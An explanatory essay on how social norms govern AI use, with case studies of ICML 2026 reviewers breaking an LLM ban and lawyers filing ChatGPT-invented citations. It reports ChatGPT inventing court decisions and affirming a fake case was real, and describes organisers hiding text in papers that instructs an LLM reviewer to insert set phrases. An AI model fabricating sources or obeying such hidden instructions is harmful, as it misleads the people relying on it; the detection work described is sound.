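# How norms, habits and culture govern the use of AI, and the problem of defining good and bad use

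## How norms, habits and culture govern behaviour

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write text, draw pictures and produce computer code for anyone who asks, and most of what people do with them is legal. But scientific conferences, professions, universities, online communities and circles of friends have developed ideas about what a decent person does with AI, and they penalize members who ignore them. Most of these rules concern large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text or code in response to written requests. The theory that explains such rules is older than LLMs and comes from philosophy, law, economics and social psychology.

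Suppose an office worker asks a colleague to comment on a draft, and the colleague pastes it into an LLM and sends back the LLM's comments as their own. If the draft contains nothing confidential, no law forbids this, and the comments may even be good. The worker may still feel cheated on finding out, because they wanted an hour of the colleague's attention and could have got the LLM's comments themselves in a minute. Whatever restrains the colleague must therefore be something other than the law, such as a norm or a habit.

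### A preference that depends on other people

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), turned this rough idea into a definition with conditions that a researcher can check. Take a rule, a type of situation and a population. The rule is a social norm in that population if a large enough part of it knows that the rule exists and applies to the situation, and prefers to conform to it on two conditions:

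- they believe that enough other people conform (Bicchieri's "empirical expectations");
- they believe that enough other people expect them to conform ("normative expectations"). Some people need the further belief that those others may punish or reward them.

Social psychologists call the two kinds of belief descriptive and injunctive norms. A descriptive norm is what people believe most others in their group do, and an injunctive norm is what they believe those others approve or disapprove of. In the office, the colleague reads the draft properly if they believe that people there generally do so and would think badly of someone who did not. Without those beliefs, the colleague may stop reading drafts properly.

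A norm can therefore exist even when nobody follows it. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's book, distinguishes people who would conform if they had the right expectations of others from people who actually conform. Everyone in an office might gladly read colleagues' drafts if they expected others to do the same, yet nobody does because each believes the rest have handed the job to an LLM.

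Bicchieri reserves the term for situations where people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the exchange of drafts fits it. With the payoffs in Bicchieri's chapter, two colleagues who both read carefully get 3 each, and two who both paste get 1 each. If one pastes while the other reads, the paster gets 4 and the reader 0. Whatever the other person does, pasting scores one point more (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two selfish people both paste and get 1 each instead of 3.

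A norm changes what the players want. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation most prefers that both players read, then that both paste, then that only they paste, and last that only they read. If these outcomes are worth, say, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *p* is the chance that the other person reads, then reading is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and pasting is worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so reading is better whenever *p* is above one half. The threshold depends on the values, but there always is one, which is why norms of this sort are fragile. Bicchieri notes that in laboratory games of this kind, cooperation starts high and drops steeply as soon as some players defect.

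Some people conform to a norm because they fear punishment, some because they want to please others, and some because they accept that the expectation is fair. The first two motives work only where other people can see what a person did. Bicchieri argues that under anonymity, a norm survives only if enough people think it reasonable. This matters for AI because a person can use an LLM alone and leave little trace in the finished text.

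When people hide their behaviour, it is also easy to be wrong about the group. Researchers in Oregon in the early 1970s asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A norm is misperceived when most members of a group are mistaken about it, often because people hide what they do or think. A rule against using AI at one's own desk is a norm about private conduct. Bicchieri suggests that such norms may outlast others because nobody observes the breaches, and may then decay very quickly once the extent of the breaches becomes public.

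### Habits, conventions, codes, taboos and laws

A habit is a behaviour that repetition has made automatic. People often follow norms automatically too, so Bicchieri distinguishes the two by asking what a person would do if everyone else stopped. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter because it is cold, and would go on wearing them if their neighbours stopped. Somebody who checks every figure in an LLM's output from long practice has a habit, but if they check because the rest of the team does and would notice a lapse, they are following a norm. Moral rules resemble habits in one respect, which is that they don't depend on what other people do or think. A person who thinks it wrong to pass off a machine's comments as their own has a reason not to do it, however many colleagues agree.

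A convention solves a coordination problem, and nobody gains by deviating from it. Bicchieri's example is the hand signals of traders on a stock exchange floor. A trader who ignores them fails to buy or sell, but faces no other penalty. A team's agreement to keep AI-generated files in a separate folder would also be a convention. Whether people are punished for breaking with a practice depends on the group. Casual dress on Fridays is only a fashion in one firm, while a street gang may punish a member who wears the wrong clothes. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, interviewed in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, describes a group's norms as shared labels that mark acts as okay or not okay, and by which the group also defines itself. Much of what people call the culture of an office or a profession consists of such labels.

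Professional codes are norms that an organised occupation has written down and attached penalties to, up to expulsion. They bind members only. Laws bind everyone in a territory, and the state enforces them, whereas the sanctions behind a social norm run from gossip to ostracism. (A sanction here means any cost that people impose for breaking a rule, from a cold reply to a fine.)

A taboo is a prohibition that covers more than the harm it guards against and is enforced by shame or exclusion. If the harm in the office is that nobody reads the drafts, a rule against sending unread comments fits that harm, but a rule that shames a colleague for asking an LLM to check spelling goes beyond it. Taboos are practical because a total ban is easy to state, but they give people who have done nothing harmful a reason to hide what they did, and this hiding produces misperceived norms.

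### Four forces on behaviour

Norms always act alongside other forces. *The Law of the Horse*, by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999), argues that four forces constrain behaviour, online and off: law, norms, markets and architecture. Architecture here means the built or physical environment, including software, and "design" is a plainer word for it. Lessig was responding to a view many people held in the early years of the internet, that governments could not regulate it.

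| Force | How it works | Lessig's example | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The state threatens punishment after the act | A speed limit of 55 miles an hour | Someone who publishes a false and damaging story generated by an LLM risks a defamation suit |
| Norms | The community punishes after the act | Members of a knitting forum turn on a person who talks politics there | Colleagues stop reading drafts for the person who pasted theirs into an LLM |
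| Market | Price limits what people can do | An online service charges by the hour | A fee for each image discourages a user from generating thousands |
| Design | The environment makes an act easy, hard or impossible | A site admits only people with a password | A university replaces an essay with an oral examination |

The forces can support or undercut each other. In Lessig's best example, a change of design disabled the other three. In a shop, law, custom and price keep pornography away from children fairly well, because a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. On the internet of the 1990s, website operators could not tell which visitors were children, so the same laws and customs would have had little effect.

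LLMs have had a similar effect on written work. Thoughtful comments on a draft used to be decent evidence that somebody had read it, because they were hard to produce any other way. Now that LLMs can write such comments, they are weaker evidence, even though the expectation that colleagues read what they comment on may be as strong as ever. A group can try to restore the evidence, for instance by asking colleagues to talk through their comments in person, or it can rely on trust.

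### The ranchers of Shasta County

The best-known field study of how much order norms can keep without help from the law is *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), by the law professor Robert Ellickson. It tested a thought experiment by the economist Ronald Coase, in which a rancher and a farmer bargain over the damage done by stray animals, starting from their legal rights. Ellickson chose Shasta County in northern California because the law there differed from place to place. On "open range", which covered most of the county, a rancher was not liable for damage by cattle that strayed onto unfenced land, while on "closed range" the rancher was liable for all of it. The county board could convert an area from open to closed, and had done so dozens of times since 1945. If neighbours bargained from their legal rights, those on open range should have behaved differently from those on closed range.

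Ellickson carried out 73 interviews, mostly in the summer of 1982, with 28 landowners and with judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He found no case in which the legal status of the land changed how neighbours settled a dispute. Simple ignorance does not explain this, since 21 of the 25 landowners he asked correctly named the kind of range they lived on. Wherever they lived, they followed the same rule of their own, that an owner is responsible for what his animals do.

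A second rule, that people should put up with small losses in the spirit of "live and let live", softened the first. The victim telephoned the owner and helped to round up the animals, and an owner who was a good neighbour came quickly and apologised. Residents kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom, covering fences, water, fire-fighting and everything else they shared, and only a lasting imbalance caused trouble. One man lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to a neighbour's cattle. He turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt.

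Sanctions escalated in steps, starting with gossip, which was usually enough. After a warning, people felt entitled to go further. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal, and he learned of two people who had shot cattle, which is a crime in California. Complaints to county officials, demands for money and lawsuits were rarer still, and established ranchers considered them a little disgraceful. In most years nobody in the county sued over stray livestock.

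Informal pressure did not work on Frank Ellis (a pseudonym), a large-scale rancher who let his herds roam and did not care what his neighbours said. They complained to the county cattlemen's association, hoping that he would mind the opinion of other ranchers, but he did not. The neighbours turned to the law only after gossip had failed. One of them, Doug Heinz, eventually seized three of the animals, sent Ellis a bill for their feed and sued for $750 when he refused to pay. Ellis countersued for far more. They settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer paid, and by then Heinz was leading a campaign to have the county close the range.

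Ellickson's explanation is that law is expensive to learn and use, while neighbours who will deal with one another for years on many matters can enforce a norm easily. He acknowledged that his sample of landowners was small and not random, and that a few people had probably recast events in their own favour. *Beastly Neighbors*, a critical review of the book that grew out of the study, credits him with showing that citizens produce order without the state, but finds little documentation of how the residents coordinated to do so. The finding that they ignored the legal boundary is better supported, because he checked the interviews against court files and insurers' recollections.

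AI use is harder to trace than stray cattle. A stray steer has a brand, and a landowner who does not recognise it can ask a public official, the Brand Inspector, to find the owner. A paragraph from an LLM usually carries no mark that a reader can see, and the person who sent it may be a stranger the reader will never meet again. Office colleagues are in a similar position to the ranchers, while an anonymous contributor to a website is in a very different one.

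### How a norm begins, and how it tips

Unlike the ranchers, who inherited their rules, people had to develop rules about LLMs within a few years. In *Shaping new norms for AI* (2024), Andrea Baronchelli points out that AI changes much faster than norms usually form. The first version of the article, *Shaping New Norms for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out three ways such norms can form.

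In the first case, a formal authority such as a government makes the rule and enforces it. The danger is that it makes the rule too hastily. In 1865 the British Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a man to walk ahead carrying a red flag. Parliament took 31 years to repeal the law.

The second route is what Baronchelli calls informal authority, which covers journals, universities, churches and other bodies that can make rules for their own members but cannot stop anyone from leaving. These bodies were the first to make rules about LLMs. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, several leading scientific publishers had ruled that it could not be an author of a paper, reasoning that an author must be able to take responsibility for the work. Some universities banned ChatGPT. Because such bodies watch each other,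 a rule can spread because the first or most prestigious of them adopted it, whether or not it was the best one available.

On the third route, a norm emerges without anyone deciding on it. People adjust to those they deal with, and several customs compete, perhaps for a long time, before one quickly replaces the others. The winner need not be the best custom. In 2023 Baronchelli, who was not writing in his first language, asked whether readers two years later would be annoyed by imperfect English that ChatGPT could have fixed, or suspicious of English that it had fixed. Either expectation could have sustained itself once enough people held it.

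In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), including Baronchelli, tested both the sudden shift at the end of the third route and the overthrow of an established custom. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both players typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and nobody knew the size of the group. Every group soon settled on one name.

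The researchers then introduced confederates who always used the same new name, regardless of the consequences for themselves. Each of the five trials had one group in which this committed minority made up less than 25 per cent and another in which it made up 25 per cent or more. In the groups with smaller minorities, on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name by the final round. In all five groups with larger minorities, most ordinary players switched. Between 72 and 100 per cent of them did so where the minority made up 25 to 27 per cent, and all of them did where it made up 31 per cent. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

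A quarter of a group can change what the rest do because people judge from a short run of experience. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the data, a player remembers about the last twelve encounters and picks the name that would have paid best in them. If 15 per cent of partners push the new name and the rest keep to the old one, the chance that a given player meets the new name in seven or more of twelve encounters is about 0.07 per cent. At 25 per cent, the chance is about 1.4 per cent, some twenty times higher. Each player who switches makes others more likely to switch, and past a certain point the process sustains itself.

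The famous 25 per cent figure is hard to apply to other settings. Centola and colleagues warned that it is not universal. Earlier estimates ran from 10 to 40 per cent, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), which surveys later work, gives a typical range of 20 to 30 per cent that varies with network structure and with how people think and remember. Bicchieri's distinctions raise a more serious reservation, because the players were choosing a convention. They had no attachment to either name, and nobody could gain by using the wrong one. A colleague who pastes a draft into an LLM does gain, and the author of the draft may resent it, so a committed minority of careful readers would face a harder task than the confederates did. But Bicchieri also notes that people often respond to the impression of a critical mass, which a small but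 vocal minority can create, and this could make the task easier.

### What a rule forbids and what a breach costs

A rule about AI can be unclear about what it forbids or approves, whether it comes from a ministry, a profession or a group of friends. "Don't use AI for this" could cover every sentence that an LLM touched, only text that nobody has read, or only use that the person concealed. Good and bad use are hard to define partly because people who agree on the slogan disagree on what it covers. Even plainly worded rules leave room for interpretation. In a study that Hadfield described to AI2050, researchers showed people pictures of clothing and asked some whether an outfit had short sleeves and others whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. People were generally less willing to say that an outfit broke the rule than that it had short sleeves.

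Punishing someone who breaks the rule requires somebody who notices the breach, is willing to act on it and can withhold something the offender wants. In Shasta County, nobody could withhold anything that Frank Ellis wanted.

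## Peer reviewers who agreed not to use AI

The organisers of a scientific conference can withhold publication, which offenders want badly, whereas Frank Ellis's neighbours had no comparable leverage. In March 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest meetings in AI research, rejected 497 papers because someone who wrote or co-wrote them had agreed not to use LLMs as a reviewer and had used them anyway.

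In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Computer science conferences publish full papers, and a paper at ICML can count for as much as a journal article. Volunteers read each submission in confidence, score it and write comments. Another volunteer, the area chair, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Authors do not learn who reviewed their work.

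*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. To find enough reviewers, ICML makes authors review in return. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by the conference's program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains that one author of each paper must be nominated as a "reciprocal reviewer", and anyone who submits four or more papers must help to run the reviews in some role. Reviewers who neglect the job risk losing all their own papers.

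This arrangement resembles the exchange of drafts between office colleagues, but among thousands of people who don't know one another's names. One ICML reviewer told Kim and colleagues that they would like to think the people reviewing their work had at least read it themselves, and that it was only fair to do the same for others.

### Two policies for a divided field

In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs at all. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) describes two anonymous surveys of past reviewers, from November 2025, that led the chairs to change this policy. The first survey went to 1,100 people, drew 150 replies, and offered a choice between limited and broader use. Several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option, so the chairs included one in a second survey, which went to 500 other reviewers and drew 74 replies. About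 40 per cent of these respondents strongly preferred a ban when reviewing, while about 30 per cent strongly preferred being allowed to use LLMs. About half would require a ban for reviews of their own papers.

The samples were small, but they persuaded the chairs that any single policy would alienate a large part of the field. They adopted two:

- Policy A forbids the use of LLMs at any stage of reviewing, except inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers.
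- Policy B allows reviewers to use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish a review they have written. They may not ask it to summarise the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review.

Under both, ICML expected reviewers to read the whole body of the paper and held them responsible for everything in their reviews.

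The surveys also shaped the details of Policy B. About 70 per cent of respondents said they were likely to use an LLM for polishing, and about 40 per cent said that a ban on help with writing would hamper them and might make them give up reviewing. The chairs acknowledged that allowing polishing ruled out some software that detects machine-written text. Summaries were the next most popular use, but the chairs left them out of Policy B because they wanted the assessment to remain human.

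Authors then said whether they required Policy A or would accept B, and reviewers said which they preferred. According to Kim and colleagues, the authors of 29 per cent of papers in the main track required A. Among the 16,824 reviewers whom the organisers asked, 16 per cent preferred A, 34 per cent preferred B and 50 per cent would accept either. Support for a ban was thus well below what the surveys had suggested. The organisers gave each reviewer a single policy for all their papers and repeated it on every paper they assigned. They put nobody who strongly preferred B under A. (Area chairs recruited another 486 reviewers while reviewing was under way, and these had to follow A.)

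Reviewers who were authors of a paper that required Policy A had to be willing to follow it themselves. Survey respondents considered this fair, but it may have led some reviewers to accept Policy A mainly because a co-author wanted it for their paper.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

ICML announced the rejections on 18 March 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers identified the reviewers. They placed text in each paper that an LLM would read but a person would not see, telling the LLM to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random, separately for each paper, from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. When a review contained both phrases, a member of the team read it to make sure that the reviewer was not just commenting on the hidden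 text.

The organisers did not use general detectors, which guess from the style of a text whether a machine wrote it. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the organisers' method, explains that some people naturally write as LLMs do, so a style test would accuse them repeatedly. With random phrases, the risk of a false accusation does not depend on how anyone writes. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false flag among all the reviews under Policy A at 0.0001.

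The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted those reviews. Fifty-one people had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed them from the pool and deleted the rest of their reviews too. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the 497 rejected papers were theirs. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration. (The first version of the announcement attributed the papers to all 506, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.)

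### Who paid, and for what

The penalty also affected people who had broken no promise. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every paper by a reviewer who violates the LLM policy, regardless of the papers' merit. Co-authors lose the paper too, although they could hardly have supervised a confidential review. Mao (2026), in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, reports that one of the 16 papers he handled was rejected for this reason. However, co-authors had chosen their reciprocal reviewer, and a conference has few other ways to punish a volunteer for a breach. Collective punishment also gives a research group a reason to make sure its members follow the policy.

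The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another leading AI conference, takes a gentler approach. It tells each paper's co-authors which of them are reviewing. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, a late reviewer and their co-authors lose access to the reviews of their own paper until the reviewer finishes. The organisers keep rejection as a last resort for gross negligence.

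Another objection is that ICML caught only the careless. The organisers conceded that the check might find only some of the most egregious cases, in which a reviewer gave the paper to an LLM and copied out the answer. An anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran after the conference suggests how much the check missed. Of 732 reviewers who said they had been under Policy A, 165 (22.5 per cent) admitted using an LLM, and the survey excluded those ICML had already caught. The 506 it caught were fewer than 5 per cent of the reviewers under Policy A. But the two percentages measure different things, since the survey also counted people who had only polished their prose, which the hidden text was not designed to reveal. The respondents were also a small and unusually diligent group. Several of the researchers had helped to organise the conference, though the findings do not reflect well on its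 enforcement.

Even so, the ban restrained many reviewers. Among survey respondents under Policy B, 91.5 per cent had used an LLM. Part of the difference from Policy A reflects who chose which policy, but the organisers also randomly assigned a policy to some reviewers who would accept either. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews from this group through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. It classed 48 per cent of the reviews under A as human-written, compared with 35 per cent under B. Pangram makes mistakes, and its figures imply far more rule-breaking than reviewers admitted to, but the difference between the groups is evidence that the ban itself changed behaviour. Most of the reviewers who had not used an LLM gave compliance with the policy as a reason.

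Policy B was no easier to follow. More than a third of the respondents under it (155 of 425) reported at least one use that it expressly forbade, most often asking for ideas for feedback or questions. About 41 per cent of respondents under Policy B had asked an LLM to check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. Those who thought they might have broken the policy often cited their workload or said they had been unsure what it allowed. Kim and colleagues conclude that conferences without robust enforcement may do better to cultivate norms and give worked examples than to impose strict rules.

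Agarwal and colleagues state that ICML did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the intentions behind them. Kim and colleagues could test whether a ban prevents bad reviews, because the organisers had randomly moved 1,686 papers from Policy B to Policy A. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of the moved papers and 26.5 per cent of those left under B, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under B were about 7 per cent longer. Area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length removed about half of that difference.

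The experiment suggests that the choice between these two policies made little difference to which papers got in. It does not show that an LLM's review is as good as a person's, because it compared two policies, both of which reviewers often broke, and some reviewers of papers under B were themselves following A.

The organisers replied that the quality of the reviews didn't matter. They said that these reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs, that Policy B had been open to those who strongly preferred it, and that the conference most needed to protect trust among researchers. This answers the complaint about quality well, because an author who required Policy A had asked for a human reader, and a reviewer who accepted the task and handed it to an LLM let that author down even if the comments were sound. It also fairly answers the complaint that others got away with it, since the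 reviewers who were caught had still broken their word, but it does little to address the effect on co-authors.

Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* cites a news report in which one critic predicted that the penalty would only demotivate reviewers, who would avoid the no-AI route in future. The reciprocity condition limits this danger, since authors who want Policy A for their own papers must be willing to review under it.

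### Judging the review instead of the tool

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) took a different approach a few months earlier. Its policy for 2026 let reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for the result. In November 2025, after researchers complained about machine-written papers and reviews, ICLR announced that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could lose their own papers, whether or not an LLM had produced the errors.

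ICLR reported in March 2026 that its organisers had run two detectors on all of its more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had classed as entirely machine-written. Area chairs treated this as one sign of low quality among others, much as they would treat a very short review. The organisers did not want to penalise reviewers whose judgements were reasonable and who had only had help with the writing. They said they would remove from the pool reviewers who repeatedly submitted low-quality reviews.

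ICML applied a rule that fixed in advance what was forbidden, while ICLR applied a standard that left the decision to someone's judgement afterwards. ICLR's approach more directly addresses bad reviews, which are the harm that authors complain about. But it depends on overworked area chairs to decide case by case what counts as bad. It is also unlikely to catch the reviewers ICML was targeting, who submit a plausible LLM-written review without reading the paper or disclosing that they used an LLM.

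ICLR has since asked for more evidence of how reviewers work. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* still permits limited help, but anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit a review must also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the LLM. The organisers treat a substantial mismatch between the assessment and the final review as misrepresentation, and may reject all the reviewer's papers. They suggest that reviewers consider submitting the original instead of using an LLM.

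### Hidden text and other remedies at NeurIPS

NeurIPS adopted hidden text in submitted papers for its 2026 conference to enforce a ban on giving confidential papers to unapproved LLMs. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the reaction. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, objected that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship on which reviewing depends. He had at first rejected a paper because he believed its authors had planted the text to manipulate reviews, which NeurIPS and ICML both forbid. The committee says it told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey argued that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure. Nihar Shah, who helped to develop the method and ran the check at ICML, said that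 researchers had shown it "overwhelming support".

The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and reviewers to commit to writing reviews without AI. The organisers used a style detector, Pangram, to check the papers. In June 2026 NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 papers, 18.4 per cent of those submitted to the track, largely because of their Pangram scores. For another 123 papers, authors had to show from earlier versions of their text that the ideas were their own. This left authors to produce the evidence, which the organisers had to do at ICML. The track chairs defended this by arguing that the research community should not bear the burden of sorting responsible from irresponsible use.

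NeurIPS is also testing a change of design, in Lessig's sense. For each paper, it randomly assigns reviewers who volunteered for the experiment to work without an LLM, with one that the conference provides, or with the same LLM and more structured guidance. The system records every exchange with the LLM, so the organisers can see what reviewers asked for.

Some reviewers have adopted the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, under which they decline to review papers whose prose appears to be predominantly AI-generated, because they cannot tell whether the claims reflect the authors' own judgement. They admit that prose is imperfect evidence of that judgement, and want conferences and journals to find better assurance before they send papers out. No organiser has to enforce the pledge, because reviewers can turn down invitations themselves.

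## Lawyers and the habit of checking citations

ICML had to write new rules about LLMs and hide text in papers to find out who broke them, but American courts and lawyers' associations have mostly relied on duties much older than LLMs. Enforcement is also easier for them, because a lawsuit usually has an opposing side with good reason to look for mistakes.

Lawyers in the United States and England argue from earlier court decisions, and they cite each one in a standard form so that a judge or opponent can look it up. An LLM can produce a citation in the correct form to a decision that no court ever made. Lawyers call these citations "hallucinations", a term borrowed from computer science.

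### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. Judge P. Kevin Castel later described how Mata's lawyers responded in his opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*.

Steven Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts. He needed federal decisions on an unfamiliar question, whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for a claim under an aviation treaty, and his firm's research service gave him little access to them. He had heard of ChatGPT from relatives and the press and took it for a kind of "super search engine". He asked it to argue his side, then to supply cases, and then for more cases, and it made them up. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so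 his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read the filing for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming that he was on holiday. He then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. One supposed decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a claim by a passenger who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* without finding it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT said it was.

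Neither lawyer told the court about ChatGPT until late May, when Schwartz wrote that he had used it to "supplement" his research. Under questioning, he conceded that ChatGPT had been his research, and said he "just never thought it could be made up."

In June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and, according to Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule makes anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. This duty continues for as long as they rely on the paper.

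Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and had misled the court. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had quickly admitted what they had done.

### Old duties applied to AI

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules of conduct most states have adapted, followed the same approach in July 2024. Its Formal Opinion 512 works through duties that lawyers already had, which Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* lists, and asks what each requires of someone who uses AI:

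- **Competence.** Lawyers need a "reasonable understanding" of the tools, or help from someone who has it, and must keep it up to date. The law firm Foley points out that the opinion even imagines a time when lawyers may have to use AI to do their job properly.
- **Confidentiality.** Lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter, according to Vaquill, a legal data company.
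- **Candour to the court.** Lawyers answer for the accuracy of everything they file, and must review AI output for errors and inventions.
- **Supervision.** Those who manage a firm must set clear policies on AI and train their staff.
- **Fees.** Lawyers may bill only for the time they actually spend, as the software vendor Briefpoint explains, however long the work would have taken without AI. They may not charge a client for learning a tool that they will use regularly.

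The ABA avoided having to define bad use of AI by holding lawyers responsible for what they file. A lawyer who files an invented case fails in the same duty whether it came from an LLM, a trainee or a faulty memory. Using an LLM's draft does not breach that duty if the lawyer checks it thoroughly. The profession can therefore enforce the duty without an AI detector, and it avoids arguments like those at ICML over whether polishing text with an LLM counts as bad use.

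But the opinion says that the amount of checking needed "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", so a lawyer has to guess what a judge will later consider enough. Checking also works best where the harm is inaccuracy. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother. The officer asked for a victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A victim's statement is meant to convey what the victim wants to say, so checking this one for errors would not have made it acceptable.

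### 2,334 cases

In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had hoped the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, and linked to a database showing that it had not (*AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had started the database that April. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases from around the world, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

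Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. He finds the cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The collection omits inventions that nobody noticed or that a judge did not mention.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill downloaded the file on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American cases, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 800 cases involving lawyers worldwide.

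A rising count could reflect growing use of AI rather than growing carelessness among lawyers. Suppose one in every thousand filings prepared with AI contains an invented case that somebody catches. The count would then be ten for ten thousand such filings and a thousand for a million. To separate growing use from growing carelessness, one would need to know how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, and the database doesn't include that number.

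American cases involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. In a 2024 ABA survey, 30 per cent of respondents used AI, so even if every lawyer had since started using it, the share would have grown little more than threefold. The rest of the increase must come from heavier use by each lawyer, poorer checking or better detection. Detection probably improved once Charlotin was collecting cases and judges knew what to look for.

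The count started to fall in 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and told Robert that better models and tools were largely responsible. The use of AI has probably kept growing, so a fall is more informative than a rise would be. But some of the fall may be due to delays in logging cases. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, while Charlotin had logged only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so he was probably still adding cases from earlier quarters.

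The errors are also changing. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) observed in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that they are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot. In February she said the problem was "getting worse—not better". Charlotin said in November that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

### Have the penalties grown?

The heaviest penalties have grown since *Mata*. The largest sum in the American data is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case with orders from December 2025 and March 2026. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations, then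 ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer in November (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

The typical penalty is no higher than in 2023. Among the American cases involving lawyers for which Vaquill found a dollar figure, the median was $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*, even counting awards of the other side's legal fees. Severe penalties are not entirely new either. In November 2023, Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days.

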